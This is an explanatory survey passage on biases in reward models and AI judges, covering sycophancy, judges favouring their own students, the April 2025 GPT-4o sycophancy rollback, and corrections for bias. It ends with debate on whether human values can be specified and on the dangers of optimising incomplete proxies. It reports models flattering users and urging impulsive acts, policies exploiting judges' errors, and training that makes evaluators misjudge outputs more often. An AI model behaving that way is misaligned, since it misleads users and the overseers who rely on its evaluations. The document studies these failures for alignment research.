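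### Sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues' covariance theorem predicts when training makes a behaviour more common. They tested the prediction on factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with three public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

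On 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies had a higher average reward than the correcting ones. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer. Because the reward favoured correction on the remaining prompts, a reward model could look sound on average while still encouraging sycophancy on a large minority of prompts.

The researchers then had a different model answer the same prompts and used best-of-N to select its replies. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. The reward gap was calculated from another model's replies, so it predicted the direction of change for replies that were not used to calculate it. They also found that the answering model was more sycophantic after PPO training than before, but this comparison pools all the prompts, so it is weaker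 evidence that the reward gap was the cause.

The 64 agreeing replies came from a model instructed to support the user, and the 64 corrections from a model instructed to be accurate. The researchers acknowledge that the reward models may partly have been responding to an encouraging or confident style. They also did not measure any labels. All three reward models had learned from human comparisons, so a human preference for agreement is a plausible explanation. The researchers cite an earlier analysis of human preference data that found such a preference after controlling for truthfulness. But the reward models may also have misjudged which answers were true.

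They conjecture that people who rate replies to their own questions reward sycophancy more than independent raters do, because a person who holds a false belief will tend to prefer a reply that repeats it. The paper doesn't test this. It also suggests that AI feedback based on explicit rules could avoid inheriting the bias. Results from Bharadwaj and colleagues cast doubt on that, because the AI judges they tested favoured sycophantic replies much more than people did. However, those judges weren't applying rules against sycophancy, and most of the prompts had no right answer.

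### Judges that prefer their own students

AI labelers may also favour text that resembles their own, a bias that human labelers can't have. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for this bias in policies trained on one model's output and judged by the same model. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained copies of a student model to imitate each set of answers. The same three models then judged the students against each other.

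Suppose a student has a win rate of a according to its own teacher and b according to the other student's teacher. The leakage score is the average, over the two students, of

(a − b) / (a + b)

If each teacher prefers its own student on 62% of prompts, then a is 62%, b is 38% and the score is 24%. If the teachers agree about which student is better, the score is zero.

With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was the same with a larger Qwen student. The large scores all involve Gemini, so GPT-4o and Llama may favour similar responses while Gemini favours different ones. If so, using a judge from a different company doesn't guarantee independent errors. The score also doesn't measure which of two disagreeing judges is closer to what people want.

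Li and colleagues varied the relationship between student and judge, using GPT-4o, Gemini and the Mistral student.

| How the student learned | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Imitating the judge's own answers | 23.6% |
| Imitating answers from an earlier student of the judge | 19.3–22.3% |
| Imitating a model from the same series as the judge | 8.9% |
| Imitating a model from a newer series by the judge's company | 2.8% |
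| DPO on the judge's labels | 5.2% |
| Reading four of the judge's answers in the prompt | −2.7% |

Only the DPO row concerns AI labels. Its students first imitated answers written by people, then learned from the judge's choices between pairs of replies. A score of 5.2% corresponds to each judge preferring its own student on about 53% of prompts. Part of this preference could be chance, since the two benchmarks have only 500 and 805 prompts and gave scores of 7.7% and 2.7%. In this experiment, students picked up much less of a judge's taste from preference labels than from example answers. That may be because imitation copies a style directly, while a choice between two replies can only favour styles already present in them.

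The judges did little better than chance at recognising their own students' replies, so deliberate favouritism is an unlikely cause. A small classifier identified with 82% accuracy which of the three teachers a student had learned from. Using another model to remove the replies' style lowered the score for one pair of judges from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting lowered it to 9.8%, and rewording the replies lowered it less.

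The researchers compared GPT-4's judgments with people's on human-labeled pairs in which one reply came from a student model of GPT-4. GPT-4 wrongly preferred the student's reply 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly preferred the other reply. Some of this gap may come from a bias toward polished but worse replies that unrelated judges would share.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

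On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to having focused too much on short-term feedback.

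OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a more detailed account. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

The ratings came from users, so the case shows how optimisation can amplify a bias in human feedback and isn't evidence of a fault in AI labels. The amplification is partly an inference, because OpenAI writes that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" but publishes no figures for that preference, the weight of the new reward or the rise in sycophancy. Users were rating replies to their own messages, which is where Shapira and colleagues expect the bias to be strongest.

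The tests before release didn't reveal the problem. Standard evaluations of behaviour generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they hadn't been asked to look for sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

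OpenAI's user trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users reward agreement, a model trained to earn their approval will also do well in these trials. Yixin Liu and colleagues found the same problem with AI judges. Policies that had learned to exploit one judge also scored well with another that shared its weaknesses. A sycophancy test with known right answers would not have depended on users' approval. OpenAI has since added sycophancy evaluations to its release process.

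### When a biased reward doesn't spread

Some policies trained on a biased reward hardly change. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) built a known bias into an AI judge and used it to reward 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters during training. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, predicted how satisfied a simulated user would be with a reply. Half of the users wanted approval for their political views or for something that would harm them. One user, for instance, wanted an excuse to drink.

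The researchers measured how much more the model encouraged harm, or echoed political views, with these users than with the rest. When the model acted as a life coach, the largest gap during training tended to be smaller for larger models (rank correlation −0.84). The largest gap tended to increase with model size when the model gave advice as a general assistant (0.81) and when it answered political questions (0.72).

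In the life-coach setting, the larger models also earned high rewards from the biased judge, but with replies that were supportive without endorsing the harmful plan. GRPO reinforces only replies that the policy itself writes, so if a model rarely encourages harm at the start, training has few harmful replies to reinforce. Eshuijs and colleagues find that this protection disappears when models learn from replies written by others. The results also depend on small details of the setting, such as whether the prompt describes the user as easily persuaded, so they don't support a general rule that larger models are safer when trained with a biased judge.

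### Corrections

Singhal and colleagues tried several ways to stop replies from getting longer. They balanced the data so that longer and shorter replies won equally often at each difference in length. They also added pairs in which a reply to the prompt beats a reply to a different prompt, which teaches relevance. In other attempts, they changed the PPO stage. The table gives the average reply length in tokens and the win rate against the policy from ordinary PPO.

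| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary PPO) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Data balanced by length | – | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Pairs with off-topic replies added | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Stronger divergence penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Reward penalty for length | failed to train | failed to train | 72, 44% |

Balancing worked very well on Stack, where the policy wrote shorter replies than the baseline and the simulated labelers preferred them. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy after balancing was 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so it may have learned little from the labels apart from length. On RLCD, the reward model's correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, although the balanced labels no longer favoured longer replies. The off-topic pairs cut the correlation on WebGPT by slightly more than half without lowering accuracy,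 and the policy's replies were 40% shorter and about as good.

To remove formatting bias, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model with two outputs whose sum is fitted to the labels. Training pushes one output to follow the amount of formatting and the other to be uncorrelated with it, and developers keep only the second. This correction reduced how often the reward model chose bold text from 89% to 50.5%, and lists from 92.5% to 53%, while accuracy on RewardBench stayed about the same. Deleting every pair with formatted replies also removed the bias, but it discarded 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate. The researchers didn't train a policy against the corrected model.

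Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on counterexamples. They made these by taking pairs in which neither reply had the unwanted feature and having GPT-4o add it to the rejected reply. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores barely changed. Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had favoured lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic replies less often, so training them against these features moved them further from people's preferences.

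Shapira and colleagues report that Papadatos and Freedman made best-of-N replies less sycophantic by subtracting a measure of agreement with the user from the reward. Under strong optimisation, a policy may still learn to agree in ways that this measure misses, such as leaving out inconvenient facts.

As a judge, GPT-4 favoured its own student. Telling it about the bias didn't help, and neither did paraphrasing the replies. Adjusting its scores with held-out examples reduced the excess of errors in the student's favour from 17.8 points to 7.3.

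Changing what the labelling prompt asks for may prevent some bias in the labels. GPT-4's labels in the UltraFeedback dataset favour formatting less than its labels elsewhere, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the prompt covers helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately. The implicit reward of a model trained on those labels with DPO was higher for bold text only 37.5% of the time and showed no bias for or against lists.

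Removing known biases can leave others in place or strengthen them. Zhang and colleagues tested a public reward model before and after its developers retrained it on data designed to remove several biases other than formatting preferences. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

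## What agreement rates show about whether human values have been specified

Older writing on AI risk held that human values are too complex to write down, so a powerful AI would pursue an objective that leaves something important out. Language models now judge questions about values much as people do, and people cite this agreement between models and human raters as evidence that a usable specification of human values already exists, or soon will.

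### What the older claim was

Much of the older writing comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), he describes a wish to get someone's mother away from the centre of a burning building. Throwing her out of the building would grant it. The wish leaves out that she should be unhurt, and a full list of such conditions would be very long.

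In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky adds that omitting a single human value can be enough to ruin the result. He gives the example of a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the desire not to keep repeating the same thing. It would replay one highly optimised experience forever. He claims that more than one omission would be this bad, but not that every omission would.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) reads MIRI's work as describing two hard problems. One is to specify a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person can. The other is to make an AI care about that function. Barnett argues that GPT-4 was already close to solving the first problem, because anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and usually get a reasonable answer, whereas a model that merely understood human values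 might lie about them or stay silent.

To support this reading, Barnett cites a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI. Soares uses the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. The first difficulty he names is that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cares about. He also treats learning the right objective and getting a system to maximise it as separate tasks, and calls both critical.

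Yudkowsky replies that MIRI never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He says the complexity of values mattered because it makes them harder to put into an AI's preferences, which is a different task from putting them into its predictions. He compares progress on prediction to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. In 2024, he added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* that makes the same distinction.

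Barnett answered that the post had explicitly rejected the view Yudkowsky was attacking. Both accept that a superintelligence would understand human values and that understanding alone isn't enough. They disagree about whether MIRI treated specification as a hard problem in its own right. The passages Barnett quotes suggest it did, although they don't show that MIRI considered specification the main difficulty. Whether a trained model adopts the values a judge specifies is a separate question.

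One commenter summarised Barnett's position as the claim that a very short program can now point to human values by calling GPT and asking what is good. Barnett called this reasonably accurate. Another commenter objected that a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers, and nobody thinks that would solve much. Defenders of Barnett replied that a stranger on the phone would know little about the decision and think too slowly, while a language model could be part of the system making the decision. But a quick, well-informed judge can still be wrong, so the argument also depends on how accurate the judge needs to be.

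### Three standards for a judge

Barnett counts a specification as adequate if it is about as good as human judgement. He argues that demanding more would be unreasonable and inconsistent with Yudkowsky's early essays, which describe the target as the judgements a person would make. But Barnett also describes the problem as specifying a function "that can be optimized safely", which may require much more than human-level judgement.

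An agreement rate measures agreement with people on ordinary cases, which is the least demanding standard. Barnett's claim relied on general experience with GPT-4, but the figures broadly support it. In *AlpacaFarm*, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of crowdworkers on about 65% of pairs, compared with 66% for another crowdworker. But these tests only compare replies to prompts, while Barnett's function would have to give the value of any outcome, including outcomes that no rater has considered.

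A more demanding standard is that the judge ranks a trained policy's replies correctly. Agreement measured before training is weak evidence that it will. In experiments by Yixin Liu and colleagues, training with judges whose agreement was about 86 out of 100 produced policies with high, mixed and low gold scores. But the standard isn't always hard to meet. When Yang and colleagues trained models on short factual answers, the judge agreed with people on 89% of answers before training and 95% afterwards.

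The most demanding standard requires a judge to stay accurate when a strong optimiser searches for its errors. In the earlier example, one reply in 1,000 was a bad one that the judge overrated, but the judge ranked only 0.2% of pairs wrongly. An optimiser that picks the highest-scoring of 16 replies has a 1.6% chance of finding at least one of these bad replies. The chance rises to 63% with 1,000 replies and almost 100% with 10,000.

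The standard a judge must meet depends on how people use it. Agreement on ordinary cases may be enough for a model that flags questionable plans for a person to review. Training a policy requires the judge to correctly rank the replies that training produces. Barnett mentions the hypothetical of connecting the specified function to a general-purpose maximiser, which would require a judge that stays right under strong search. Vojta Kovarik, another participant in the discussion, argues that the worry was always about powerful AIs and includes whether they would still care about human preferences under much stronger optimisation.

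### Optimising an incomplete objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which leaving anything out of an objective eventually does unlimited harm. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, and utility rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. An AI receives a proxy objective that rises with some attributes and ignores the rest. It then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

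If this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the AI could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes.

Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The table adds invented starting values. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Those two stay equal to each other, as do diversity and well-being, and no attribute can fall below zero.

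| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy raises utility at first, because the system had neglected revenue and engagement. After the halfway point, further gains in the proxy reduce diversity and well-being so much that utility falls, ending below its starting value.

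The floor at zero limits the loss in this example. By the main theorem, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually makes utility arbitrarily low if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This is guaranteed if and only if, for every level of utility, the set of possible states that reach it is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. One sufficient set of conditions includes the requirement that each attribute becomes less valuable, relative to the resources it requires, as its amount grows.

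The theorem assumes that the proxy stays fixed and ignores at least one attribute completely, so it doesn't show that every small error in a judge leads to disaster. A language model judge has learned from a huge amount of human writing, so it probably gives some weight to most things people care about. In the example, even maximizing a proxy that gave diversity and well-being half their proper weight would still lead to a utility of 19.0, close to the best possible 20.

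However, if an attribute rarely differs between the replies in the test pairs, an agreement rate can't show whether a judge gives that attribute little weight or none. For example, the earlier judge favoured flattery and still reached 98.5% agreement.

The AI in the model can also change every attribute of the world, while a policy that writes chat replies has far less control. The paper's NeurIPS 2020 meta-review was positive overall but included a concern about how well the results apply to current real-world settings.

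### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a proxy must reveal about what people want before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, and not the actions that lead to them. Under their assumptions, an agent that performs above a safety threshold t needs a proxy with at least this much information about the true reward:

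information ≥ (1/p) · KL(t ‖ q)

For any given outcome, a capable agent that tried to bring it about would have some average chance of success across possible environments. Here p is that average for the outcome where it is highest, and q is slightly above what the agent would achieve by maximising an objective unrelated to human preferences. The divergence is between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities t and q.

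With t = 0.5 and q = 0.01, the divergence is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. One choice between two replies provides at most one bit, so human labels alone would have to include at least 2.3 million comparisons, which is a lot but not impossible. A language model also learns about human preferences from its other training text.

Marklund and colleagues reach a much larger figure because they expect acceptable outcomes to be far rarer. In their example of a coding agent, specifying one outcome could take terabytes. Any particular outcome would probably be impossible to achieve, so the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of alternatives.

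Their theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one outcome is good provides no information about similar ones. A second version allows perfect generalisation within known groups of outcomes and none between groups. Neither version fits a language model judge well, because such a judge is useful mainly for applying what it has learned to new cases. The result therefore supports the claim that maximising an imperfect objective can be dangerous more strongly than it supports any estimate of how much information a real judge would need.

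### Limits, updates and additional judges

Developers can avoid the most demanding standard by limiting optimisation. Marklund and colleagues prove, in a result they call Goldilocks' Law, that even if a proxy can carry only a little information, some combination of proxy and optimisation strength does better than a policy chosen without any information. Their objective has the same form as the one used in preference training, but neither the theorem nor an agreement rate gives the right optimisation strength. In experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, the proxy reward kept rising after the gold score had started to fall. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that limiting optimisation also limits its benefits.

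Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest keeping the attributes that the proxy omits constant. With a suitable proxy, any increase in the proxy then also increases utility. They note that keeping the omitted attributes constant is difficult when they are numerous and unknown.

They also analyse a proxy that people update at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes for which an extra unit of resources would add the most utility. In the recommendation example, these are initially revenue and engagement. All four attributes become equally valuable at the halfway stage, so people would stop there, with utility at 20 instead of 14.1.

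This guarantee holds only if the AI doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can respond. Without the condition on waste, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch the AI off immediately. If both conditions hold and people can keep the omitted attributes constant, a version of the method reaches the best possible state.

For a judge, the equivalent is to retrain it on new human labels of the policy's latest replies. This should correct errors that people can recognise, but not errors they share with the judge, which it may reinforce. In the study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, human evaluators misjudged 31% of the programs the model wrote before training and 46% of those it wrote afterwards.

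Combining judges helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose one bad reply in 1,000 fools each of two judges, and their errors are independent. Only one in a million then fools both. A search through 1,000 replies has a 63% chance of finding one that fools a single judge, but only a 0.1% chance of finding one that fools both. If the search covers a million replies, the chance of fooling both rises to 63%. Real judges often share errors, which is why nine of them provided only about two independent votes in the result that Gupta and Joshi cite.

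Human raters would also fail under strong search, since they can be flattered or misled. This supports Barnett's view that it is unfair to criticise language models for lacking an ability people also lack, but neither kind of judge is safe to optimise against. People usually judge a few options and can take longer over a suspicious one, whereas a reward model may score millions of replies that training has selected for their high scores.

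### Which human judgements count

Even perfect agreement with human labels would specify human values only if those labels were the right reference. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for labelers, who can extend the designers' judgements to new cases, provide evidence, or act as representatives with some authority to decide how a model should behave.

When labelers extend the designers' judgements, the designers' own judgements are the standard for a correct label. OpenAI's developers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, to their own preferences. They tended to reject labelers who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A judge that matched the remaining labelers perfectly would have reproduced OpenAI's preferences as the labelers understood them, which may differ from the preferences of people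 in general.

When labels are evidence about a fact, such as the correct dose of a medicine, the fact determines which labels are correct. A judge that disagrees with the labelers may therefore be more accurate than they are.

Labels can also be evidence of what a community thinks. Suppose 60% of people find a joke acceptable and 40% find it offensive. A judge that always outputs "acceptable" matches a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. One that outputs "acceptable" 60% of the time, at random, matches only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), although its outputs reflect the range of opinion better. Coyne argues that agreement between labelers is the wrong check in such cases, because the disagreement is part of what developers are trying to measure. The same applies to agreement between a judge and a single label.

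Authority depends on who decides as well as on what they decide. Coyne suggests that labelers could have authority if they are a representative group and the developers agree to be bound by their choices. An AI judge that predicted every decision of such a group wouldn't gain the group's authority by doing so. In Collective Constitutional AI, a representative group writes the principles and a language model applies them, so the model extends the group's judgements.

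Many labeling instructions don't make clear whose standard labelers should apply. Someone asked to choose the less harmful reply could apply company policy, their own view or what they believe most people think. The resulting labels mix answers to different questions, so an agreement rate based on them is hard to interpret.

Coyne recommends separating these questions and choosing a reference for each. Designers could decide on a model's tone, and experts could check its medical facts. For politically contested questions, such as whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer, Coyne recommends letting a representative group decide. Barnett's standard of an average person's judgement doesn't fit all of these cases. For example, it would be a poor standard for the dose of a medicine.
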